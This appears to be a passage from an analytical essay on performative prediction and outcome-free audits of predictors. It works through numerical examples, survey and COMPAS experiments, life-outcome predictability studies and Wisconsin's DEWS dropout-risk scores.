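The optimal model fails the same audit because it looks overconfident. An auditor would recommend θ = 0.267, which fits the existing data better, with a loss of 0.179 instead of 0.183. But if the model's owner made this change, the milder forecasts would change how the coins land, and the loss would rise to 0.186.

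"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, since the loss function doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good. If heads stands for default, the optimal model achieves its low error partly by pushing high-risk borrowers into default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) treats forecasting outcomes and steering people towards good ones as separate goals that can conflict.

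### When retraining settles down

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the coin example, each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. Starting from 0.2, θ becomes 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and so on towards the stable model at 0.25. Each round reduces the distance to the stable model to a fifth of what it was.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which uses three constants:

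- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They use the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum as the parameters change.
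- β, the smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast its slope changes when the data or the parameters change.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. Under this condition, a change in the model shifts the data so little that the next model changes by a smaller amount. For the coin, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1 and the factor is 0.2, as in the sequence above.

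Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the model makes a single forecast for everyone. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 50% and 1 if it is lower, so no stable model exists. This would happen at a school that tutored every pupil whose forecast risk of dropping out was at least 50%, if tutoring always worked and every untutored pupil dropped out. If the school forecasts 100%, it tutors everyone and nobody drops out. Retraining on those data gives a forecast of 0%, so the school stops tutoring, everyone drops out, and the next forecast returns to 100%.

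Even when retraining converges, the result can be bad. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this bound is sometimes too loose to be informative. In its counterexample, every data point has the value z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Let β and γ be 1, let ε be 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², which is lowest at the two ends and highest at 0. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A company that starts with one of the best models, θ = 1, will move to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and approach the worst model, θ = 0. At every step, the new model would look better than the old one on the latest data. The same thing happens in this counterexample whenever ε is between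 γ/(2β) and γ/β.

### Two predictors that an outcome audit ranks in the wrong order

The coin has no context variable, so it can't show how performativity affects the test of outputs against context. For that we can use a score with two ingredients:

h = 0.5 + 0.1W + 0.2S

W is the context and S is another recorded fact about the person. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. We can compare two populations that receive the same scores.

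In the first population, the outcome rate before deployment is 0.5 + 0.1W, so S is noise. Once the score is in use, people act on it, and each person's outcome rate moves by half of the score's deviation from 0.5. For example, lenders may charge more to people with high scores, who then default more often.

In the second population, S does predict the outcome before deployment. The outcome rate is 0.5 + 0.1W + 0.2S, so every score is exactly right. After deployment, everyone who scores above 0.5 gets help that lowers their risk by 40 percentage points. Only people with S = +1 score that high, and the help cancels their additional risk from S.

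| W | S | Score | S is noise: rate before | S is noise: rate after | S is real: rate before | S is real: rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.6 | 40% | 45% | 60% | 20% |
| +1 | −1 | 0.4 | 60% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| +1 | +1 | 0.8 | 60% | 75% | 80% | 40% |

An auditor who arrives after deployment and has complete outcomes will measure the following:

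| | S is noise: before | S is noise: after | S is real: before | S is real: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of score and outcome within contexts | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Squared error of the score | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Backward prediction baseline | 0.24 | 0.2275 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Backward rounding baseline | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance of scores explained by W | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

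The outcome audit gets both populations wrong. Where S is noise, scores within a context differ from their average by 0.2 and outcome rates now differ from theirs by 0.1, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The auditor would conclude that the score contains information about individuals beyond their background. It does, but only because the score itself created the differences. (The score still does slightly worse than the backward prediction baseline, because it overstates those differences.)

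Where S is real, the score was right about everyone, and the help it triggered cut the overall outcome rate from 50% to 30%. In the resulting data, the covariance is zero, the score meets the definition of a backward predictor, and its error is 0.28, worse than the 0.20 that stereotyping would achieve. Kim and Perdomo describe the same paradox in school early warning systems, where successful help makes correct warnings look inaccurate. An auditor who compared the two scores by squared error would prefer the one whose individual component was noise.

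The backward rounding baseline is 0.04 throughout, because deployment changed the outcomes but not the scores or contexts. An auditor who uses it will correctly report that background explains 20% of the variance in scores, however people respond to them. But this figure is the same for both populations, so the test cannot distinguish a correct warning from noise that later came true.

Collecting more outcomes after deployment would not solve the problem. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) lists evidence that predictions change outcomes in lending, medicine and education, and proves that this effect is generally impossible to identify when the predictor always gives the same output for the same features. Where S is noise, for instance, the outcome rate after deployment is 0.5 + 0.15W + 0.1S. The same data would arise if S raised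 the risk and nobody responded to the scores. To separate these explanations, an auditor needs further assumptions or predictions that vary among people with identical features, for example through randomisation or the kind of intervention testing that *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes.

Outcomes from before deployment would give the right answer in both populations, but such data are often unavailable because an older model was already in use. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated how much error results from ignoring the older model's effect on outcomes. Suppose predictions shift outcomes by α times their value, and a lender fits a new model to data gathered under an old scoring rule. If the lender then changes the rule, the new model's squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new scores. With α = 0.5 and scores that typically differ by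 0.2, the increase is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Gathering more data under the old rule does not reduce this increase.

Where S is noise, a model retrained on the latest data would produce the score 0.5 + 0.15W + 0.1S, and after another round, 0.5 + 0.175W + 0.05S. The spurious effect of S halves each time, while the effect of context grows towards 0.2W, twice its original size. Over three rounds, the share of the score's variance that W explains rises from 20% to 69%, then 92%, then 98%. The model eventually becomes a purely backward predictor that is perfectly calibrated, although half of the gap it predicts between the two contexts is caused by its own predictions.

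Where S is real, retraining alternates between two models and never settles, for the same reason as in the tutoring example. The first retrained model gives everyone either 0.2 or 0.4. Nobody scores above 0.5, so nobody gets help and the original risks return. The next retrained model is therefore the original score. W explains 20% of the variance in one round and 100% in the next, so an audit result applies only to the version of the predictor that the auditor tested.

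### When the output test is unaffected

Hardt and Kim remark that performativity can rule out using the backward prediction baseline but does not affect the backward rounding baseline. This is true for a fixed predictor under what Kim and Perdomo call outcome performativity. In their setting, features come from a distribution that never changes, the predictor or decision-maker then selects a prediction, and the outcome occurs with a probability that depends on the features and the prediction. Their example is a system that predicts which pupils will graduate. The prediction can affect whether a pupil graduates, but not the pupil's demographics or past test scores.

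If the features and context stay the same, the auditor collects the same pairs of W and h(X) no matter how Y changes. Both populations in the example above meet this condition.

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also lets features respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a bank where both outcomes and features can respond. The bank charges customers with high predicted risk higher interest rates, which make default more likely, and customers change their payment patterns to get better scores. According to the survey, the bank might account for the effect of interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate, but the customers' behaviour is harder to deal with.

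Researchers call this second problem strategic classification. An institution reveals a rule, and people then change their features to get a better result, weighing the benefit against the effort. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit data, letting applicants change features such as the number of open credit lines but not their age. Under their assumptions about effort, each applicant shifts every changeable feature by an amount proportional to its weight in the model. If the score is a weighted sum, all scores then fall by the same amount, so the variance within contexts stays the same.

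But some people can change their features more easily than others. In the example with W and S, suppose S = +1 means a high credit card balance. Applicants from the low-risk context have savings, so they pay off their cards before applying, and those who would have scored 0.6 now score 0.2. Applicants from the high-risk context can't do this. The formula is unchanged, but the variance within contexts falls from 0.04 to 0.02, and W now explains 67% of the variance in scores instead of 20%. An audit done before the launch would badly understate how closely the scores now follow background.

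Predictions can also change the context. Suppose the bank's prices drive away applicants from the high-risk context until they make up only a tenth of all applicants. The variance within contexts is still 0.04, but W now explains only 8% of the total variance, because most applicants come from the same context. People can also change the context variable. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine families buying books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success. An auditor might well have used that number to measure family background.

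Finally, past outputs can affect later inputs. Outcome performativity is plausible for a single round of predictions, but this year's default is part of next year's credit file. Suppose the bank scores people for a second year with the same formula, and S now records whether they defaulted in the first year. W would explain 34% of the variance in the second scores if the first scores had no effect on outcomes, and 41% if outcomes moved by half of the first score's deviation from 0.5, as in the population where S was noise. The basic framework of Perdomo and colleagues leaves out this accumulation because it assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what was deployed before it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the data also depend on earlier deployments.

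In all these cases, the auditor can still measure how well context predicts the current outputs. But the auditor can't apply a result from one period to another, so they should repeat the test on recent applicants.

### Calibration on data that the predictor has shaped

Under weak calibration, the backward rounding baseline also measures how much information scores contain about outcomes within contexts. A careful auditor might therefore check calibration after deployment, and might choose a more demanding version of it. One such version, multicalibration, requires each score to match the outcome rate not only overall but also within every group in a chosen collection, such as women, people under 30, or women under 30. In general, it requires that

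E[c(X, p)·(Y − p)] ≈ 0

for every test function c in a collection, where p is the prediction. A test function can pick out a group, a range of predictions, or a combination of the two. Weak calibration is a mild version that uses only two test functions per context: one that equals 1 for people in that context and 0 for everyone else, and the same function multiplied by p.

Calibration in every group looks like strong evidence that a predictor is good, but predictions that change outcomes can be calibrated without containing any information about people's prior risk. Suppose everyone starts with a 50% risk, and receiving a score shifts a person's risk by the full difference between the score and 0.5. A person who receives a score of 0.7 then has a 70% risk. Scores assigned at random would therefore pass every calibration test in every group.

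Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an institution can always find a multicalibrated predictor for the data that the predictor induces, as long as features stay fixed and outcomes are bounded. This holds however outcomes respond to predictions, even if they jump at a cutoff. The algorithm for finding the predictor repeatedly issues a prediction rule, observes an outcome and adjusts the rule. The final predictor picks one of the past rules at random for each person. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. For yes/no outcomes and squared loss, a predictor that passes a suitable collection of tests is also performatively stable.

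Perdomo then showed that such a predictor can be as bad as possible. In the counterexample there are no features, and the probability of the outcome depends only on the prediction p. It is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Any single prediction is therefore wrong by one percentage point. But a predictor that randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is right on average, because half of the people have a 51% risk and the other half have a risk of about 49%. No test that varies continuously with p can detect a problem, since the two predictions are almost identical. (An auditor who separated the two exact values would notice the one-point errors.)

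This predictor explains none of the variance in outcomes, and its squared error is about 0.25, the maximum performative risk in the example. If the institution instead predicted 0 for everyone, only 1% of people would have the outcome and the error would be 0.01. Predicting 1 for everyone would give the same error, with 99% having the outcome. An auditor who looked only at data from the randomised predictor would see well-calibrated forecasts of events that seem inherently unpredictable.

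In the tutoring example, a multicalibrated predictor could forecast a dropout risk of exactly 50% for half of the pupils and just below 50% for the rest. The school would tutor the first half, the other half would drop out, and the average forecast would match the dropout rate. If the school instead forecast 50% for everyone, it would tutor everyone and nobody would drop out. Both predictors have a squared error of about 0.25, but only the first, under which half of the pupils would drop out, would pass the calibration audit.

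## Tests on survey data and recidivism scores

Hardt and Kim tried their baselines on two US household surveys and on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. All three datasets contain outcomes, so they could compare the baselines with the predictors' accuracy.

### Medical care and poverty in two panel surveys

Hardt and Kim wanted public records on individuals that included both general background facts and facts specific to the task. They also wanted an outcome that clearly came after the features and that a model could predict reasonably well. Panel surveys suit this purpose because interviewers question the same people in several rounds, so a researcher can take features from one round and outcomes from a later one.

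The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) records how much health care people in the US use. Hardt and Kim took 28,512 people from the 2019 file and used the year's first round of interviews to predict whether each person's total use of care that year was high or low. They chose a cutoff that made the two classes about equal in size, so always guessing the larger class is wrong 46.83% of the time. They trained logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting (the last two combine many decision trees), and repeated the runs with ten random seeds.

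For W, Hardt and Kim used age, then race, then both together, and finally every variable that the survey's documentation classes as demographic, including ethnicity, education, marital status, nationality and languages spoken. With this last set, the backward baselines performed nearly as well as the models that had every feature, whichever kind of model they used. Hardt and Kim published the errors only as charts, so they give no exact size for the remaining gap.

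The yearly total also counts care from the round that supplied the features, so part of the outcome did not come after the features. If anything, this flaw strengthens the finding, because answers about someone's current health should be most useful for predicting care in the same months, and only the full models had those answers.

Age makes the result harder to interpret. Older people tend to need more care, and a doctor would take age into account too, so a model that relies on it is stereotyping only in a weak sense. Because the cutoff is near the middle, the result also may not extend to the commercial tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which was meant to find the few patients who needed the most care. Background facts that separate heavy users from light ones may be much less useful for finding those patients.

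The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) follows people's incomes and their use of government programmes. Hardt and Kim used features from the first wave of its 2014 panel to predict an outcome in the second wave. After cleaning, the data had 39,720 rows and 54 columns. They based the outcome on the official poverty measure, which compares a family's cash income with a threshold, but again set the cutoff near the middle, where a constant guess is wrong 48.88% of the time. The models therefore predicted whether people were in the better-off or worse-off half of the sample, not whether they were poor. The contexts were education, race, both together, and a full demographic set that added age, gender, marital status and citizenship. All three kinds of model gave similar results. Across their tasks, Hardt and Kim concluded that predicting the past is a strong way of forecasting the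 future.

The surveys are good evidence that the baselines are easy to compute and that a few background facts can predict some outcomes almost as well as a full set of features. They are weaker evidence that an audit can work without outcomes. Everyone's outcome was available and nobody acted on the predictions, so the surveys had neither of the problems that motivate the method.

The experiments were also an easy test of the calibration assumption. Hardt and Kim report that minimising the loss produced weakly calibrated predictors, but they trained those predictors themselves, on people from the same surveys. A vendor's model trained elsewhere some years ago would not have that advantage.

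### COMPAS scores

COMPAS is closer to what auditors would face in practice, because its formula is secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including whether their parents have ever been sent to jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS then gives them a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

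In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS for racial bias and released a dataset of its scores and records of who reoffended within two years. Hardt and Kim acknowledge that these data are too flawed for developing new risk scores, and used them only to demonstrate an audit. They found that a single feature, prior convictions, appears to account for all of the score's predictive power.

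This is less surprising given how modest that power is. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) measured accuracy on the same data. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and the researchers' own logistic regression was right 68% of the time. Human participants were right 64% of the time with immediate feedback on their answers and 62% without it.

The two loan predictors had equal losses but used different information, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that COMPAS relies on prior convictions. But it suggests that courts gain little accuracy from the rest of the questionnaire.

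The COMPAS test used outcome data even for the baseline that doesn't need it. A score from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, so Hardt and Kim first refitted the scores to the reoffending data. This replaced an arbitrary scale with one that matches observed rates, bringing the scores closer to the calibration that the theory assumes. An auditor without outcomes could not have refitted the scores, but could have predicted the raw score from W under squared loss, or predicted the low, medium and high labels. Neither approach would measure how much information the scores contain about reoffending.

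COMPAS is also the only one of the three cases in which people may have acted on the predictions. According to *Psychological AI*, US courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. If judges detained or supervised some people because of their scores, this may have changed who reoffended, and refitting would have built the effect into the audited scores. The outcomes in the other two experiments were not distorted in this way, but neither experiment involved a deployed predictor. None of the three studies tested the method under the conditions for which Hardt and Kim recommend it.

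### Which facts belong in the context

COMPAS looks like a backward predictor if prior convictions count as context. But convictions depend partly on a person's own conduct, so a score that tracks convictions is not stereotyping in the way that a score based on parents' education is. Convictions, like arrest records, also depend partly on policing.

Hardt and Kim mostly use time to decide what belongs in W, though they admit that it is an imperfect guide. For example, a person's prior convictions were settled before the prediction but after the person was able to act.

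Political philosophy suggests another way to choose W. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the economist John Roemer both distinguish people's circumstances from the things we can hold them responsible for. On this view, it may be fair for someone to do worse because of their choices, but not because of their circumstances, so W should contain circumstances. The test result then has moral weight because a backward predictor treats people according to facts they aren't responsible for.

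Roemer's theory also suggests a way to handle mixed cases like convictions, because it compares people's efforts only with those of others in the same circumstances. If people who grew up in one neighbourhood average four convictions by the age of 30 and people from another average two, someone with three is below average for the first neighbourhood and above average for the second. A score that follows the raw count treats someone with three convictions the same wherever they grew up. An auditor who agrees with Roemer would leave convictions out of W and include the neighbourhood, so that only the part of the record that neighbourhood predicts counts as circumstance.

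An obvious objection is that any predictor will look backward if W is rich enough. The two loan predictors illustrate this. One used only parents' education and the other used only missed payments, which were unrelated to each other. The share of the variance in scores that W explains depends entirely on what the auditor puts in it:

| Context chosen by the auditor | Predictor that uses parents' education | Predictor that uses missed payments |
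|---|---|---|
| Parents' education | 100% | 0% |
| Missed payments | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Adding a fact to W cannot lower this share in the population. Once W contains every feature the predictor uses, the share is 100% for any fixed rule, even one that forecasts perfectly. An auditor could therefore discredit a score by adding facts to W, and a vendor could clear the same score by removing them.

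Hardt and Kim answer that choosing W "is not a purely technical question" and is open to debate for each task. This seems right, but it concedes most of the objection. It means that a predictor is backward only relative to a list of facts, so two people who agree on every number in an audit can still disagree about whether the predictor stereotypes. The test still helps them, because they can argue about whether convictions are a circumstance instead of guessing what COMPAS does.

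Auditors can limit manipulation by fixing W before they see any scores and by reporting several contexts, from the narrowest to the widest. Hardt and Kim's survey experiments partly follow the second practice, starting with age or race and ending with the full demographic set. Their clearest result for MEPS comes from the widest set, which includes education and marital status, so it is weaker evidence for anyone who regards those two as choices.

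The right W also depends on whose outcome is being predicted. A mother's education is a circumstance for her child, but for the mother it is partly a result of her own choices. It could belong in W when a model predicts the child's school grades, but not when a model predicts whether the mother will lose her job.

### Hundreds of life outcomes

Hardt and Kim deliberately chose outcomes that models could predict reasonably well. Many outcomes that interest schools and social services are much harder to predict.

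The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition that used data from a study following thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9, and could see the outcomes for half the families.

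The organisers scored each submission by its R² on the other families. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of guessing the average, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0 or less. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

The organisers also built a benchmark with only four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. For a child's grades, the benchmark is close to a backward prediction baseline plus one fact about the child. The best submissions beat the benchmark only slightly, and many did worse.

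The submissions also resembled one another. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Weak predictors tend to agree in this sense even if they have nothing in common, so the resemblance is little evidence that the teams had all found the same pattern. Suppose two calibrated models each have an R² of 0.05 and use unrelated features. Their predictions typically differ by about 0.32 standard deviations of the outcome, while each misses the truth by about 0.97. Both models' predictions stay near the average because their features explain so little of the outcome. The outputs of a weak predictor are therefore easy to predict with a small absolute error, which is another reason to compare the rounding baseline with a constant guess.

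Six outcomes are too few to show whether life outcomes in general are hard to predict. In October 2026, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues) reported results for 484 outcomes from the same study, now called the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study. The outcomes covered subjects such as health, school, money and relationships, for both parents and children. The paper again used data from birth to age 9 to predict outcomes at age 15, and its cleaned dataset had more than 15,000 features.

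For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models with different algorithms, settings and numbers of features. Choosing the best of so many models and scoring it on the same data would exaggerate its accuracy, so they chose it on one part of the data and scored it on another. So far they have used only 2,121 families, half of the total, and they will repeat the analysis on the other half after peer review.

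The median R² of the winning models was 0.03. It was 0.06 for composite scales, such as a measure of material hardship that averages 11 questions, and 0.02 for all other outcomes. For 31% of outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average.

Cantrell and colleagues compared each winner with a regression on the single feature most strongly related to the outcome in the training data. The median gain from the full procedure was 0.01. Even among the tenth of outcomes that were easiest to predict, where the winners had a median R² of 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. The one-feature model did better than the winner for 31% of outcomes.

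| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the winning model | R² with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Complex models predicted height better than a simple model whose only feature was the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the simple model also reached 0.62.

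This benchmark differs from a backward baseline because its one feature can be anything in the data. Sex is a background fact, but the best feature for another outcome might be an earlier measurement of that outcome or something the person did. So the study is good evidence that large models improve little on small ones, but it doesn't show how much of the small models' success comes from background.

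Low scores in one study don't prove that people's lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the Challenge had few families relative to its number of variables, and that the survey missed important factors. They cite interviews with 40 of the families, focused on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One child did better than predicted because of a strong network of people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Other prediction errors came from events after the last survey interview.

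Adults may also be more predictable than teenagers. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an R² of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their 40s. They also cite high accuracy for some predictions of school dropout, which is what the Wisconsin scores predict. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only the parents, against 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. They add that deployed models often predict outcomes weeks or months ahead instead of six years, which should make prediction easier. But a deployed model has to predict outcomes for a later period than the one it was trained on, which their models did not have to do.

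### Reading a baseline when little is predictable

When nobody can predict an outcome well, almost every model has a loss close to the backward prediction baseline. For example, if a yes/no outcome happens to half of the people, a constant guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. A model with an R² of 0.03 has an error of 0.2425. If context alone reaches an R² of 0.02, the backward prediction baseline is 0.245.

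An auditor should ask how much of the model's improvement over a constant guess can be matched using context. In this example, the answer is 0.005 out of 0.0075, or two thirds. The model's 1% improvement on stereotyping is hard to interpret by itself because the model improves on a constant guess by only 3%, so it would barely beat the baseline even if W were a coin flip.

That fraction is hard to measure with outcomes. In a sample of 2,000 people, the difference in R² between the model and the baseline would be 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.019, so the auditor could not tell whether context matched nearly all of the model's performance or only about a third of it.

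The test without outcomes is much more precise here because scores contain none of the luck that makes outcomes noisy. If the model is weakly calibrated, W also explains two thirds of the variance in its scores, and the same 2,000 people would give an estimate of this share to within two or three percentage points. Hardt and Kim's method has this advantage even when outcomes are available.

Context explains 67% of the variance in the scores but only 2% of the variance in what happens to people. The first number alone could be misread as evidence that background largely decides people's futures, when the model merely had little else to use. If the model's R² is zero, as it was for many of the outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues studied, the test still returns a share of the variance in the scores, but the model has no predictive power for context to explain.

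Poor predictability also changes what the result implies for policy. Hardt and Kim advise hesitation about basing policy on a predictor that can't clearly beat the backward baselines, and suggest working on people's background conditions instead. The first recommendation holds for a model with an R² of 0.03 regardless of how much W explains, because such a model can hardly distinguish between individuals.

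The second needs separate evidence, because the share of variance that W explains doesn't show how large the differences between contexts are or what causes them. Those differences can be large even when individual outcomes are nearly unpredictable. With two equally common contexts, an R² of 0.02 corresponds to outcome rates of 43% and 57%. A gap of 14 percentage points between children from different backgrounds would concern a school district, even though knowing a child's background would barely help predict that child's outcome.

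## A deployed system: dropout scores in Wisconsin schools

In 2011, Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling school districts. The governor refused and cut state funding for public schools by nearly $800 million. In 2012, the department began piloting a computer model instead, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, a summary by The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology. The model, called the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), predicted how likely each middle-school pupil was to finish high school on time.

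*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), the first large evaluation of the system, later centered on whether to help districts or individual pupils. Hardt, who devised the test of outputs with Kim, was a co-author.

### How DEWS worked

DEWS used more than 40 features, including attendance, test scores, suspensions, race, sex, family income and facts about the pupil's school. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew. It therefore trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

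The output was a probability of graduating, so a low score meant high risk. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 out of 100 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on schedule. DEWS also gave each score a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, and compared the result with a cutoff of 0.785:

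- High risk: the score plus the margin was below the cutoff. About 11% of pupils got this label.
- Moderate risk: the cutoff fell within the margin. About 6% got this label.
- Low risk: the score minus the margin was above the cutoff.

The department advised schools to deal with high-risk pupils first but did not require it. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to sort incoming ninth-graders. About two thirds of districts logged in each year, though what they did next varied. One superintendent told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data". A high-risk label did not always lead to help. In Racine, middle schools used DEWS to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom.

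### Good ranking, bad probabilities

Perdomo and colleagues had scores and outcomes for about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. The AUC, the ranking measure also used in the credit-score audit, was 0.80, below an early estimate of 0.86.

The scores were much too low as probabilities of graduation. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-White pupils with a score of about 0.6. The scores were closer to the actual graduation rate for the non-White pupils, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

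Help prompted by the warnings can't plausibly explain most of the error here. Effective help could make the scores look too pessimistic, but it would have had to raise the graduation rate of White pupils who scored 0.35 by 45 percentage points, far more than any effect that Perdomo and colleagues found.

Helping high-risk pupils graduate would also make the ranking look less accurate. Suppose each high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating by five points. Without the labels, about 65% of the high-risk group would have graduated instead of 70%, and the gap between them and the low-risk group would have been 32 points instead of 27. If help had raised the high-risk group's rate to 97%, the same as the low-risk group's, the labels would have appeared to have no predictive value.

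The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. This error rate is a poor measure of the system. A high-risk label meant that a pupil's chance of graduating was below 78.5%, so most correctly labelled pupils could still graduate, and every pupil who graduated because a school helped them would count as an error.

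The Markup also found more errors for Black and Hispanic pupils, which can be true even though the scores are better calibrated for non-White pupils. If more pupils in one group really are at high risk, more of that group's eventual graduates will have been labeled high-risk, even when the scores are accurate.

### Did the label help?

To measure the effect of the labels, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. A pupil whose score plus margin was 0.784 got a high-risk label, while one at 0.786 got a moderate-risk label. Two such pupils hardly differ in any other way, so comparing them is almost like running an experiment. The method has three steps:

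1. Take the pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff. There were 1,888, all in districts that logged in at least once a year.
2. On each side of the cutoff, fit a straight line relating scores to graduation.
3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1). Pupils did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, and those on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds, as the method requires.

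An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rate between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. It is also plausible, since Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation by seven points. But the Wisconsin estimate is fragile. It fell to 2.4 points when Perdomo and colleagues doubled the range of scores around the cutoff, which gave them a sample of 3,461 pupils. Separate estimates for girls, non-White pupils and pupils from low-income families were all below three points, with wide intervals.

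The Markup summarised this result as "no effect", which is too strong because the study could not distinguish a useful effect from none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, it would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cutoff, or roughly 16 yearly cohorts instead of four.

Even a precise estimate would have covered only the difference between two labels for pupils near one cutoff. The design can't show what happened to a pupil with a score of 0.4, or whether schools that helped both groups did some good. It also combines benefits and harms in a single estimate, and pupils told The Markup that the labels were stigmatising. The two Black students who wrote The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) had learned about DEWS only from a reporter, so until then any effect on them would have come through how staff treated them.

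Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test, which looked for effects away from the cutoff. Adding the DEWS scores and labels to a model that already had the pupils' features barely improved its predictions of graduation, with an R² of 0.184 compared with 0.183 without them. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the variation in predictions that the test needs came only from the yearly retraining.

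### Predicting graduation from schools and districts

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models on about 160,000 of the pupils and tested them on the other 40,000 or so. One used only school and district features, such as the cohort's average test scores, local incomes and spending per pupil. The other added individual features, such as the pupil's own attendance, test scores, race and disciplinary record. They compared the 11% of pupils whom each model ranked most at risk:

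| | All features | School and district features only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores | 1.1 standard deviations below the mean | 0.7 standard deviations below the mean |

Adding the individual features cut squared error by about 10%. It also raised the AUC by 0.082, or 10.2%, which implies that the AUC was about 0.80 with school and district features alone and 0.89 with all features. The model using only school and district features therefore ranked pupils about as well as DEWS had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DEWS, which had to predict outcomes for future cohorts, while the new models learned from other pupils in the same cohorts.

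With school and district features as the context W, the smaller model's error estimates the backward prediction baseline. The test needed graduation records because it used context to predict outcomes rather than DEWS scores. The first eighth-graders with DEWS scores were due to graduate in 2018, and the fourth cohort in 2021.

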